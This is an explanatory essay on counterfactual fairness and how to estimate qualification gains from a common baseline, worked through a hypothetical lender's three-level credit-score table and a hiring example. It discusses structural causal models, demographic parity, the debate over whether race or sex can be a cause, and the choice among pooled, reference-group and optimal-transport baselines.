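# Counterfactual fairness and the estimation of qualification gains from a common baseline

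## The question and the causal tools it needs

A lender's records show that applicants from one group, defined by a characteristic such as race or sex, have higher average credit scores than applicants from another. Belonging to the lower-scoring group may have held people back through worse schooling, worse jobs or earlier refusals of credit. An earlier factor, such as the family a person was born into, may have influenced both their group and their score. The lender wants to know how much of the gap the characteristic itself caused, but it cannot work this out from averages alone. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the study of when automated decisions treat people fairly, have borrowed tools for such questions from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

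The characteristic is the sensitive attribute, written S, on which decisions should not unfairly depend. It takes the value s+ for the advantaged group and s− for the disadvantaged one. The credit score is an example of a qualification, written X: a measured level of suitability for a decision. An invented population with three levels of qualification is enough to work through the whole method:

| Group | Share of applicants | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Mean level |
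|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s+ | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| s− | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Pooled | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 2.06 |

Among 1,000 applicants, 600 belong to s+ and 400 to s−. The pooled row weights each group by its share, so level 1 gets 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.32. The two means differ by 0.6 of a level.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl and define it as a triple (U, V, F). V is the set of observable variables, and U is the set of background variables, which are unobserved causes that the model does not explain. F contains one function for each observable variable, which takes that variable's direct causes and some of the background variables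 as inputs. The values of the background variables determine all the other values through these equations, so all the randomness in the model comes from U.

Every such model has a causal graph, with an arrow running from each direct cause to its effect and no path that leads back to where it began. The smallest model for the lender has two equations:

S = f_S(U_S)

X = f_X(S, U_X)

Its graph is S → X, where S is the attribute and X is a person's score. The variable U_X stands for everything else that affects the score, such as diligence, luck or health.

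An intervention, written do(s), replaces the equation for S with S = s and leaves f_X unchanged. Kusner and colleagues compare this to an outside agent forcing the variable to a value, as an experimenter does in a randomised trial. The algebra is easy, but it is harder to say whether the intervention means anything when S is race or sex. The definitions below assume that it does.

### Three different quantities

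P(x | s) is the share of people with attribute s who are at level x. The lender reads it from the records, where P(3 | s−) is 0.20.

P(x | do(s)) is the share who would be at level x if an intervention set everyone's attribute to s. It can differ from P(x | s) when a confounder, a common cause of both variables, is at work. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a small linear model in which Z causes both A and Y, and A also causes Y. One might think of Z as family wealth, A as schooling and Y as earnings. Set every coefficient to 1 and let the background variables be independent standard normals, and the equations become

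Z = U_Z

A = Z + U_A

Y = A + Z + U_Y

Forcing A up by one unit raises Y by 1 on average. Yet people whose observed A is one unit higher have a Y that is 1.5 higher on average, because people with a higher A also tend to have a higher Z. Z therefore accounts for a third of the association. An analyst with data on only A and Y could not separate this third from the effect of A.

The third quantity, the counterfactual qualification X_s, is the qualification level a particular person would have had if their attribute had been set to s. For an applicant in s− at level 1, for example, we can ask what level the same applicant would have had with the attribute set to s+. A structural model computes this by holding the person's background variables fixed while changing the attribute.

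P(x | do(s)) is not enough to determine how changing the attribute would affect a particular person, as an example from Loftus and colleagues shows. In it, the attribute and the outcome are each 0 or 1. For half the population the outcome equals the attribute, and for the other half it is the opposite. Half the population gets outcome 1 whether everyone's attribute is set to 1 or to 0. Changing the attribute therefore has no effect on the distribution of outcomes, even though it reverses every person's outcome.

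Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, sort causal questions by how much they require us to know about outcomes under different interventions. Some require only the separate distribution of the outcome under each intervention, which a randomised experiment can supply. Others require knowing how the same person's outcomes under different interventions are related. No experiment can show this, because nobody experiences both, so the analyst has to assume the relationship.

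### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues put their fairness criterion at the level of the individual. Write Ŷ for the prediction or decision, and Ŷ_s(U) for the value it would take, given background variables U, if the attribute were set to s. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every observed x and s, every outcome y and every alternative value s′,

P(Ŷ_s(U) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_s′(U) = y | X = x, S = s)

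Both sides condition on the same evidence, what the lender observed about this applicant, and differ only in the subscript. The equality means that the applicant's chance of each decision is the same in the actual world as in one where the attribute had been different, along with the credit score and everything else the attribute affects. The definition uses probabilities because the evidence may not determine U exactly. To compute either side, one infers U from the evidence, sets the attribute and solves the equations again.

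A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or through other variables. The background variables qualify, provided the analyst can recover them, but in many applications few other variables do.

The criterion applies to decisions, whereas the lender's question about the gap concerns the qualification that feeds into them. Both use the same causal tools and rely on assumptions that data can't fully test. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, even experimental data, so they treat the untestable parts of a model as conjectures open to revision.

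### Why leaving the attribute out can fail

A lender might hope to avoid all this by deleting race and sex from the application form. Researchers call this policy fairness through unawareness, and Kusner and colleagues test it on an imagined car insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars more than others do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The insurer can observe the car's color and the driver's race, but not aggressiveness.

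Let C measure the preference for red, S the driver's race, U aggressiveness and Y the accident rate, and suppose

C = αS + βU

Y = γU

An insurer that leaves race out and regresses Y on C gets a prediction whose slope on C is

λ = βγ·Var(U) / (α²·Var(S) + β²·Var(U))

λ is not zero, so changing S from 0 to 1 changes C by α and the prediction by λα. With all three coefficients equal to 1 and equal variances, λ is one half. Suppose two drivers are equally aggressive, but one has S = 1 and the other has S = 0. The first driver's C is one unit higher, so their predicted accident rate is half a unit higher and they are charged more, although both drivers will have the same number of accidents on average.

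Now let the insurer use both C and S. Least squares gives C the coefficient γ/β and S the coefficient −αγ/β, and the prediction works out as

(γ/β)(αS + βU) − (αγ/β)S = γU

Race cancels out once the insurer subtracts its effect on the driver's choice of car, but the insurer needs to know the driver's race to do this.

Adding the attribute back to the regression works in this graph, but neither adding it nor leaving it out works in general. In a second example, neighbourhood replaces the car and arrests replace accidents. Race influences where people live, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there. A regression of arrests on neighbourhood and race still gives predictions that depend on race, because race influences the arrests themselves.

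*Counterfactual Fairness* also tests unawareness on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. It assumes that race, sex and an unobserved variable called knowledge together produce entrance scores, college grades and first-year law grades, and it uses the fitted model to generate each student's counterfactual scores. A predictor of first-year grades that ignored race and sex still shifted when the students' race was changed, though less than one that used them. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted links from sex to the scores were weak. The two counterfactually fair predictors were less accurate than the unaware one, with typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929 against 0.894. The comparison takes the assumed model as true, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it measures unfairness in law schools.

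Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a programme for patients at risk of misusing opioids. Each week, software decides whether a patient gets a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a live counsellor. Earlier research had found that Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. Software that uses pain reports but not ethnicity could therefore underestimate these patients' pain and assign the counsellor's calls to other patients.

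An auditor can make the same mistake. If the auditor changes only the recorded attribute, an unaware predictor's output stays the same, however much the attribute influences it through other columns. A true do(s) would also change the credit score. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) includes this kind of flip as a baseline, with the warning that it ignores causal propagation.

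### Demographic parity

The best-known alternative requires no causal model at all. Demographic parity holds when each decision is equally common in both groups:

P(Ŷ = y | S = s+) = P(Ŷ = y | S = s−)

Suppose the lender approves everyone at level 3 and nobody else. This rule does not use the attribute, and it approves 50 per cent of s+ and 20 per cent of s−. The lender could restore parity by also approving members of s− at level 2, who make up 30 per cent of that group. It could also restore parity by refusing levels 2 and 3 in s− and approving only level 1, which makes up 50 per cent of the group, but this policy would be absurd. Zhang and colleagues describe a subtler version of the problem, in which a university reaches parity by admitting the women who had faced the fewest barriers and passing over those who had faced the most.

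The sensible parity rule approves applicants at level 3 in s+ and at levels 2 and 3 in s−. Whether it is also counterfactually fair depends on the structural model, and two models that reproduce the table exactly lead to different conclusions. In the first, people would keep their rank if the attribute changed, so the upper half of one group corresponds to the upper half of the other, and everyone gets the same decision in both worlds. In the second, a person's level under one value of the attribute is independent of their level under the other, so an applicant in s− at level 1, whom the lender refuses, would have had an even chance of approval in s+.

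Researchers have argued over how much counterfactual fairness and demographic parity differ. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, offered proofs that each criterion implies the other. To show that counterfactual fairness implies parity, they reason that the background variables are independent of the attribute, so decisions based on them must be too. For the reverse, they take any predictor that satisfies parity, treat its output as the background variable, and observe that a decision based on this variable does not change with the attribute.

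Ricardo Silva, who co-authored the original criterion, rejected that second step in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), objecting that relabelling a predictor's output does not make it a cause of anything. His counterexample standardises a normally distributed score within each group. The result satisfies parity by construction, but whether a given person would have had the same standardised score in the other group depends on the correlation between that person's two potential scores, which cannot be learned from the data. The lender's table has the same problem, with three levels instead of a normal distribution, and Silva seems plainly right on this point. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a narrower equivalence, under its own causal model, between counterfactual fairness and parity among people who share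 the same value of an unobserved variable, a value that still has to come from the model.

The first direction still holds where nothing confounds the attribute. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for unconfounded models of a well-known case of suspected sex bias in graduate admissions. If S and X have no common cause, the lender's original rule, with approval rates of 50 and 20 per cent, cannot be counterfactually fair, and we can conclude this without structural equations. Passing the parity test, however, would not have shown whether the rule was counterfactually fair to individuals.

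### From a gap to a gain

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) answer the question about the gap with an estimate. They study a simulated bank whose loans raise customers' later credit scores if they repay and lower them if they default. They call a lending policy fair in the long run if both groups can expect the same total gain in qualification. Counting only the gains made after lending begins would leave out the lead that s+ already has, so they add a fictitious period before the first loan, in which both groups start from the pooled distribution, (0.32, 0.30, 0.38) in the example. They then ask what qualification each person would have had if the attribute were set by intervention. Averaging the value of the moves from the baseline to these qualifications over the population gives a gain G_s for each value of the attribute. In the final measure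 of fairness, the difference between G_s+ and G_s− represents the groups' unequal start.

An analyst who wants to reproduce the estimate and use it has these steps to take:

1. Say what setting the attribute to s means for a characteristic such as race or sex.
2. Choose the starting distribution that the groups are to share.
3. Estimate P(x | do(s)) from the records, which requires an assumption about confounding.
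4. Infer each person's X_s, which requires a structural model as well.
5. Put a value on each move from the starting level to X_s, and average the values to get G_s.
6. Train a decision policy that equalises the groups' total gains, or one whose decisions do not depend on the attribute.
7. Vary the assumptions and record how far the estimates move.

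## What it means to set a sensitive attribute

Setting S = s in a model does not specify what would have to be different in the world. The analyst still has to decide what S refers to, which other variables it influences, and whether all of those influences count as unfair. A hypothetical hiring decision shows how much these choices matter.

Anna applies for an engineering job. The employer adds her points for training to her points for experience and hires anyone who reaches 10. The recruiter also gives one extra point, perhaps without noticing, to anyone he takes for a man. Anna has 5 points for training and 3 for experience, so she scores 8 and is not hired. In the analyst's model, sex also has two earlier effects. If Anna had been born male, her school would have steered her towards physics, which would have added 2 points for training. She would also have taken no career break when her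 children were born, which would have added 1 point for experience.

| What the analyst changes | Training | Experience | Recruiter's point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| The entry on the form, which the recruiter never sees | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| The sex the recruiter perceives | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Sex at birth, with all its effects | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Sex at birth, in a model with no arrow from sex to experience | 7 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
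| Sex at birth, with training held at its actual value | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

### Recorded, perceived or present from birth

Changing the entry on the form doesn't help Anna. If S means the sex that the recruiter perceives, changing it gains her a point, but she still falls short. The timing of the change matters, because if her teachers had also taken her for a boy, she might have gained the training points. Many researchers mean something closer to the fourth row. Zhang and colleagues describe a world in which a university applicant's biological sex is "switched to the opposite value", and use the assumed causal graph to determine what else changes.

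To answer the lender's question, S must be defined so that setting it can change people's lives before they apply. If S meant the group that a loan officer perceives on the day of the application, setting it would leave every credit score unchanged, and G_s+ and G_s− would be equal however large the gap in the records. An analyst who defines S as the attribute at birth also has to assume that it matches what somebody entered on a form, because people are grouped in the records by that entry.

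### Effects and paths

In a causal model, an intervention changes only what lies downstream of it, as *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out, so every arrow the analyst draws or leaves out can alter the counterfactual. Without the arrow from sex to experience, Anna's total falls from 12 to 11. An arrow can also determine which group does worse. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two observers who apply different causal models to the same decisions. Setting gender to female rather than male lowered the share of people above a cut-off of 0.70 by 15 percentage points in the model with a direct arrow from gender to the outcome, but raised it by 3.7 points in the model without that arrow.

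*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) argues that if a sensitive attribute is a social construct that has shaped other variables, such as a person's schooling or income, a counterfactual that changes the attribute should change those variables too.

Other researchers find this too sweeping because they think some effects of an attribute are legitimate grounds for a decision. *Simulating counterfactuals* (Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola, 2023) uses a path-specific definition, which counts only some routes from the attribute to the decision as unfair and holds the other direct causes of the outcome at their observed values. In the paper's recruitment example, changing an applicant's gender changes the given name but not the education, since education affects job performance. Under this rule, Anna would keep her training and experience and get 9 points. An analyst who accepts differences in training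 but objects to penalising career breaks would hold only the training fixed, and Anna would narrowly get the job.

Leaving out an arrow and calling a path fair can lead to the same arithmetic, but data on women's careers could show that the missing arrow was a mistake, while no data could show who ought to bear the consequences of unequal schooling. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) leave that judgement to society rather than to the modeller in *What Is Fairness?*, which proposes training models on a fictitious world without the attribute's effects. Lear and Zhang's estimate sets the attribute and lets everything downstream respond, so it counts every path from the attribute to the credit score.

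### The attribute's own causes

Setting an attribute does not change its causes. An applicant's race does not influence their mother's race, so a lender could use the mother's race in its scoring formula and still satisfy the definition of counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues attribute this loophole to the choice of protected attributes, not to the definition. If race is protected and the mother's race is one of its causes, then the mother's race should be protected too, a requirement they call ancestral closure.

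Adding the mother's race to the list of sensitive attributes also changes what the lender is estimating. Suppose that discrimination against the mother kept the family poor, and that growing up poor lowered the applicant's score. If the analyst sets only the applicant's race, the family stays poor, and the mother's race is a confounder because it affects both the applicant's race and the score. If the analyst sets the race of both, the family's wealth changes too, and the effect of its poverty on the score counts as part of the effect of race. The share of the gap that the lender ascribes to race can therefore depend on which generation the analyst starts from. The same reasoning applies to grandmothers and any earlier ancestors in the graph.

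### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Some statisticians doubt that race and sex can be causes. Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, recounts that Paul Holland and Donald Rubin coined a motto for this view, "no causation without manipulation", which Holland published in 1986. The motto requires the researcher to name an intervention that somebody could hypothetically make, even if carrying it out would be unethical or physically infeasible. One version of the argument holds that race fails this test because it is essential to who a person is, so the same person could not have had a different race and there is no counterfactual to describe.

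Holland's example was the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring and pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*, the difficulty is that "manipulating being female" could mean several different things. Anna's table lists some of them. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) add that with race everything is "post-treatment". A group assigned at birth comes before nearly everything a researcher can measure about a person, which leaves little to hold fixed when comparing people.

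In a 2018 paper summarised in Lewis's *Non-Manipulable Causes* (2026), Judea Pearl replies that replacing an equation in a structural model defines the effect of race, gender or obesity whether or not anyone could bring the change about. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) borrows a comparison with smoking from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger. Researchers are not allowed to make people smoke, but they learn what smoking does by comparing smokers with otherwise similar non-smokers.

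This seems right about what researchers are able to do, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Everybody knows what making someone smoke would involve, but with sex the analyst would still have to pick a row of the table, and the replaced equation looks the same for every row.

Kusner and colleagues partly fill the gap by treating an intervention on race or sex at a particular time as shorthand for many narrower interventions. Each of these might be feasible, even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For Anna, they might include a different name on the application, different advice at school and a different division of childcare. This gives do(s) a meaning, but only after someone has chosen a list of interventions, and the totals of 9, 10 and 12 come from different lists.

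Experiments can carry out one of the narrower interventions. In a 2004 study that Mossé and colleagues discuss, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to CVs and sent them to employers. The CVs with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more invitations to interview. Kusner and colleagues interpret name-swapping as an intervention on one aspect of race, the perception of it.

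Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reject this solution. They argue that because people disagree about what race is, nobody can say what a perception of race is a perception of without first settling on an account of race. The objection has less force against the experiment, which shows that the names made a difference whatever the employers had in mind. Weinberger similarly argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* that well-designed experiments can test for at least some kinds of discrimination even though race is causally complicated.

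Such experiments still cover only a small part of what the lender wants to know. A new name on a CV doesn't change the applicant's schooling or credit history. Mossé and colleagues also point out that if most discrimination happens at the interview, a study of invitations will miss it.

### Attributes that consist partly of their effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a deeper objection, which would hold even if it were possible to intervene on any variable. Structural models assume modularity, meaning that an intervention on one equation leaves all the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for social categories, because many of the things a graph shows as effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

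Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an analogy. A graph with separate nodes for being Catholic and attending Sunday Mass allows an analyst to send every Catholic to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, while "Catholic" keeps its meaning and its other effects. They find this absurd, since attending Mass is part of what makes the religion what it is. They call such a relation constitutive. A cause comes before its effect, whereas the parts of a thing make it up at the same moment. Pearl's defence of hypothetical interventions doesn't help, in their view, because the intervention changes what the category is. Similarly, removing a hydrogen nucleus from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which has its own properties.

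Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants were admitted. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. Pearl's graph has one arrow from sex to admission and a second route through the choice of department, so an analyst can use it to ask how women would fare if they chose departments as men do. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. They argue that sex would be a different category in a world without that association, so we could not necessarily use its effects there to judge whether admissions in this world were discriminatory.

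They also ask why anyone singles out sex for protection. A university that turned away people with attached earlobes would be acting arbitrarily, perhaps cruelly. But schools, employers and families don't sort people by their earlobes, so the refusals would lack what makes sex discrimination a distinct kind of wrong. An analyst who separates sex from its social patterns to isolate a "direct effect" may be removing the reason for measuring that effect.

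Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by elimination. If races do not exist, as racial sceptics hold, there is nothing to set. If race is a social construct, they say, the concept serves the fight against injustice, and an analyst arguably cannot vary it apart from that purpose. This leaves race as a biological trait, a view they regard as scientifically outdated. Their stress on purpose strengthens the step about social constructs, but I think the step still needs more argument, because citizenship is a social construct and people change it with real consequences.

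They also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about a person the same, but the definition lets everything downstream of the attribute change. Their practical advice is still sound. They want designers to write down, before computing anything, what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by treating race as a random variable.

### Race as an abstraction

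Mossé and colleagues accept that race consists partly of social facts and still treat it as a cause. They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, one can say this is because the object is crimson or because it is red. Changing the colour from red to blue also changes the shade, so a single model that contains both would break modularity. Separate models for shades and colours, linked by a rule that assigns each shade to a colour, avoid this problem. The colour model is a good abstraction if every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the pecking.

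On this account, race is like the colour, and ancestry, appearance, names, schooling and social position are like the shades. Setting a person's race means changing enough of these features for the rule to assign the person to another race. This answers the objection that causal models can't represent constitutive relations at all.

Setting a person's race could mean making any of several changes, and their effects may differ. Replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, on a CV may alter an employer's response by a different amount from replacing Greg with Jamal, although both changes suggest the same race. For Mossé and colleagues, whether such effects are similar enough for race to work as a cause is largely an empirical question. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* is more doubtful and recommends suspending judgement, arguing that race often violates the conditions for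 causal inference.

Choosing what to hold fixed when changing a sensitive attribute also involves values. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex, but the majority held his attraction to men fixed, while the dissenters held his homosexuality fixed.

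Mossé and colleagues also separate two questions that people tend to conflate in this dispute. One is whether a person would have fared better with a different race, given what race now is. The other is whether they would have fared better if society had constructed race differently, which is close to the question Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to ask. The lender's estimate addresses only the first. Even for that question, the analyst should read G_s as an average of changes made to one person at a time, with the rest of society as it is. If all 400 members of s− moved into s+ at once, there would be no disadvantaged group left, and the equation for credit scores might no longer hold.

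### Backtracking counterfactuals

One way to avoid the dispute is to leave the attribute alone. An ordinary counterfactual keeps a person's background variables and overrides an equation. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and supposes that the background variables were different. The formal version comes from von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, who illustrate it with a model of this form:

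A = U_A

B = A + U_B

C = A + B + U_C

Suppose we observe A = 1, B = 2 and C = 2, so that the background variables are 1, 1 and −1, and we want to know what C would have been if B had been 3. An intervention sets B to 3 and leaves A at 1, which makes C equal to 3. Backtracking instead changes the background variables so that B comes out as 3. If U_B had been 2, C would have been 3. If U_A had been 2, A would have been 2 and C would have been 4. Splitting the change equally between U_A and U_B gives C = 3.5. The backtracking answer therefore depends on a rule about which background changes to consider and how much weight to give each one.

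Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich apply the idea to fairness in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*. Loftus also helped develop the original criterion. They hold the protected attribute fixed, vary only what a person could change, and ask what would explain a different decision. They don't override any equations, so they don't need to assume modularity.

In a hiring example from Bynum and colleagues, an employer takes anyone from the majority group but takes minority applicants only if their qualifications exceed a threshold. Suppose qualifications follow a standard normal distribution in both groups and the threshold is zero. The majority applicants who could get the job then average 0, while the minority applicants who could get it average about 0.8. Bynum and colleagues call the range of circumstances in which a person would get the job their opportunity,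 and they define effort as the distance between the person's present state and one of those circumstances. Anna would need 2 more points of training or experience and a man with the same record would need 1, a comparison that doesn't require imagining Anna as a man.

This is a useful measure of the barriers people face as they are, but it does not produce X_s. Suppose the lender approves only level 3 and counts effort as the number of levels a person still has to climb. The average effort is 1.3 levels in s− and 0.7 in s+. The difference is the same 0.6 of a level as in the original records, and the calculation does not measure how much of it the attribute caused.

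## Choosing a common starting point for the groups

Group s+ starts 0.6 of a level ahead of the other group. To add this lead to the gains people make once lending begins, the analyst has to express it as moves by individual people, and each move needs a starting point.

### A period before the first one

Lear and Zhang number their fictitious period t = 0 and the first real one t = 1. At t = 0 both groups have the pooled distribution P(x), and an intervention do(s) then changes each group's distribution to P(x | do(s)) at t = 1. They assume that nothing confounds the attribute and the qualification, so P(x | do(s)) equals the group's row in the lender's table.

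For the 1,000 applicants, with each level climbed counting as one unit, the construction gives:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Mean level | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0, pooled | 320 | 300 | 380 | 2.06 | |
| t = 1, after do(s+) | 200 | 300 | 500 | 2.30 | 0.24 |
| t = 1, after do(s−) | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1.70 | −0.36 |

So G_s+ is 0.24 and G_s− is −0.36. Their difference is 0.60, the same as the gap in the records. The gap is now a difference between two averages of individual moves, and the lender can add it to whatever the groups gain or lose once lending begins.

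### Who contributes to the average

The fictitious period sounds like a time before the attribute had affected anyone, but the formula for G_s does not describe such a time. It compares each person's observed X with their X_s, and the observed X already carries the effect of the attribute the person actually has. Setting an applicant's attribute to s+ when it is s+ already changes nothing in the equations, so X_s+ equals X for all 600 members of s+. They contribute nothing to G_s+. The whole of the 0.24 comes from the 400 members of s−, who would rise by 0.6 of a level on average:

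G_s+ = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

G_s− = 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.36

G_s+ is the gain that members of s− would get from changing to s+, averaged over the whole population, with everybody else's gain counted as zero. It does not measure the benefit that members of s+ got from belonging to s+. Because it is a population average, it depends on the sizes of the groups. If s+ had 900 members and s− had 100, G_s+ would be 0.06 and G_s− would be −0.54, although the average effect of changing a person's attribute would be the same as before. The difference between G_s+ and G_s− would still be 0.60. An analyst who wants the average effect on members of s− can divide G_s+ by that group's share of the population, which with the original group sizes gives 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6.

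The pooled distribution P(x) does not represent fair conditions either. If discrimination lowered the scores of s−, P(x) includes those lowered scores. Using it as the baseline assigns both groups the current distribution of the whole population, which the larger group influences more.

### The advantaged group's distribution

A different starting point is the "fictitious, normatively desired" world that Bothmann and colleagues propose in *What Is Fairness?*, in which the protected attribute has no effects. Unlike a counterfactual, which moves a person to the other group and leaves the causal graph intact, this world keeps people in their own group and removes the arrows that carry the attribute's effects.

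Deleting an arrow does not determine what the scores would then be. In the lender's model, X = f_X(S, U_X), so deleting the arrow from S to X means replacing f_X with a function of U_X alone. That function could be f_X(s+, U_X), f_X(s−, U_X), or any average of the two.

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, use one group as the reference. In their credit risk example, men are the reference and keep their values. A woman who outranks 30 per cent of women of her age receives the value of a man who outranks 30 per cent of men of that age. To estimate this value for the amount of credit requested, for example, they fit one model to the women and one to the men. They measure how far the woman's amount lies from the prediction of the women's model, find the rank of that deviation among the women's deviations, and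 add the men's deviation of the same rank to the men's prediction for her age. They then do the same for savings and for repayment, following the order of the arrows in the causal graph. They argue that because the method changes only the effects of gender, it does not require defining an intervention on gender itself.

In a German data set of 1,000 borrowers, the method changed a 22-year-old woman's recorded savings from small to larger and raised the loan amount she had requested. Her predicted chance of being a good risk rose from 0.58 to 0.79. The method did not change men's records, but some of their predictions changed because Bothmann and colleagues retrained the model on the altered data. One 57-year-old man's predicted chance fell from 0.91 to 0.87.

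In the lender's population, with s+ as the reference group, the same mapping lifts 120 members of s− from level 1 to level 2 and another 120 from level 2 to level 3. The other 160 members of s− and everyone in s+ stay where they are. These moves total 240 levels, or 0.24 per applicant, which equals G_s+. An analyst with this baseline would thus start from the distribution that Lear and Zhang reach at the end of do(s+).

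Choosing the advantaged group, s+, as the reference implies that anyone would achieve its scores without the disadvantage, and that the whole gap is a loss to s−. This would be wrong if the gap came from favours to s+, such as loan guarantees from well-placed relatives. Without those favours, the scores of s+ would change to be more like those of s−.

Bothmann and colleagues accept that men, women or something in between would be equally valid references for removing the effect of gender. They tried mapping women to men and men to women in 1,000 simulated data sets. The average difference between men's and women's predicted risk fell from 0.112 to −0.002 in the first case and to 0.007 in the second. People's ranks were nearly the same in the two versions, with a correlation of 0.96, but the general level of the predictions shifted. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger,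 Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) also describes the two directions as interchangeable for this purpose. The 2023 paper recommends moving the smaller group towards the larger for statistical efficiency, which has no bearing on which group's scores are unfair.

### A distribution between the groups

Other researchers change the scores of both groups. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) moves both groups to the Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of distributions. The aim is to keep the shared distribution as close as possible to both originals, so that the altered scores retain as much information as possible for the lender's predictions. For a single score, the barycentre is easy to compute by averaging the two groups'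 scores at each rank.

An applicant who outranks 30 per cent of s+ is at level 2, and one who outranks 30 per cent of s− is at level 1, so the midpoint for that rank is 1.5. The midpoint distribution has 20 per cent of people at 1, 30 per cent at 1.5, 30 per cent at 2.5 and 20 per cent at 3, with a mean of 2.00. Members of s− rise by 0.3 of a level on average, and members of s+ fall by 0.3. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) justifies the halfway point by this equality, measuring movement as the expected squared distance for a member of each group, which is 0.15 here for both. No applicant in the records scores 1.5, so the analyst has to treat the levels as points on a continuous scale.

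The midpoint averages the groups' scores, while the pooled distribution combines their members, so the two can have the same mean but different shapes. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* weights each group's scores by its share of the population, among people of the same underlying ability. Applying those weights to the lender's groups as a whole would move the two middle scores to 1.6 and 2.6 and the mean to 2.06, the same as the pooled mean. On average, scores in s− would then rise by 0.36 and scores in s+ would fall by 0.24. Unlike equal weights, population weights give a larger group more influence on the target.

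Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, argue for the midpoint over the privileged group's distribution, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had earlier used as the target. They object to imposing one group's distribution on everyone else. They also warn that the midpoint can hurt a generally disadvantaged group that does better than the midpoint in some setting, because moving to it takes away part of that success. An analyst should therefore look at the actual scores before applying the midpoint.

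All of these baselines remove the whole difference between the groups. This fits a view that Zehlike and colleagues call "we're all equal", which holds that group differences in the data come from discrimination, faulty measurement or other outside factors. The opposite view, "what you see is what you get", takes the data at face value. Zehlike and colleagues add a parameter θ that runs from 0, where the scores stay as they are, to 1, where both groups reach the midpoint. Setting θ to one half would leave a gap of 0.3 levels in the example. They regard the choice of θ as normative.

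Leininger and colleagues likewise say that equal rates across groups are justified if one presumes that discrimination and biased data collection account for all of the difference. In the 2022 Wisconsin mortgage records they use, lenders approved 67.9 per cent of White applicants and 48.6 per cent of Black applicants. An analyst who equalises these rates has to presume that discrimination and biased data collection explain the whole 19.3-point gap.

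### Lowering the scores of the advantaged group

A midpoint baseline lowers some people's scores, which invites the old "levelling down" objection from moral philosophy. The objection is that someone who cared only about equality would prefer a world where everybody is equally badly off to one where some are better off than others. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies this objection to algorithms.

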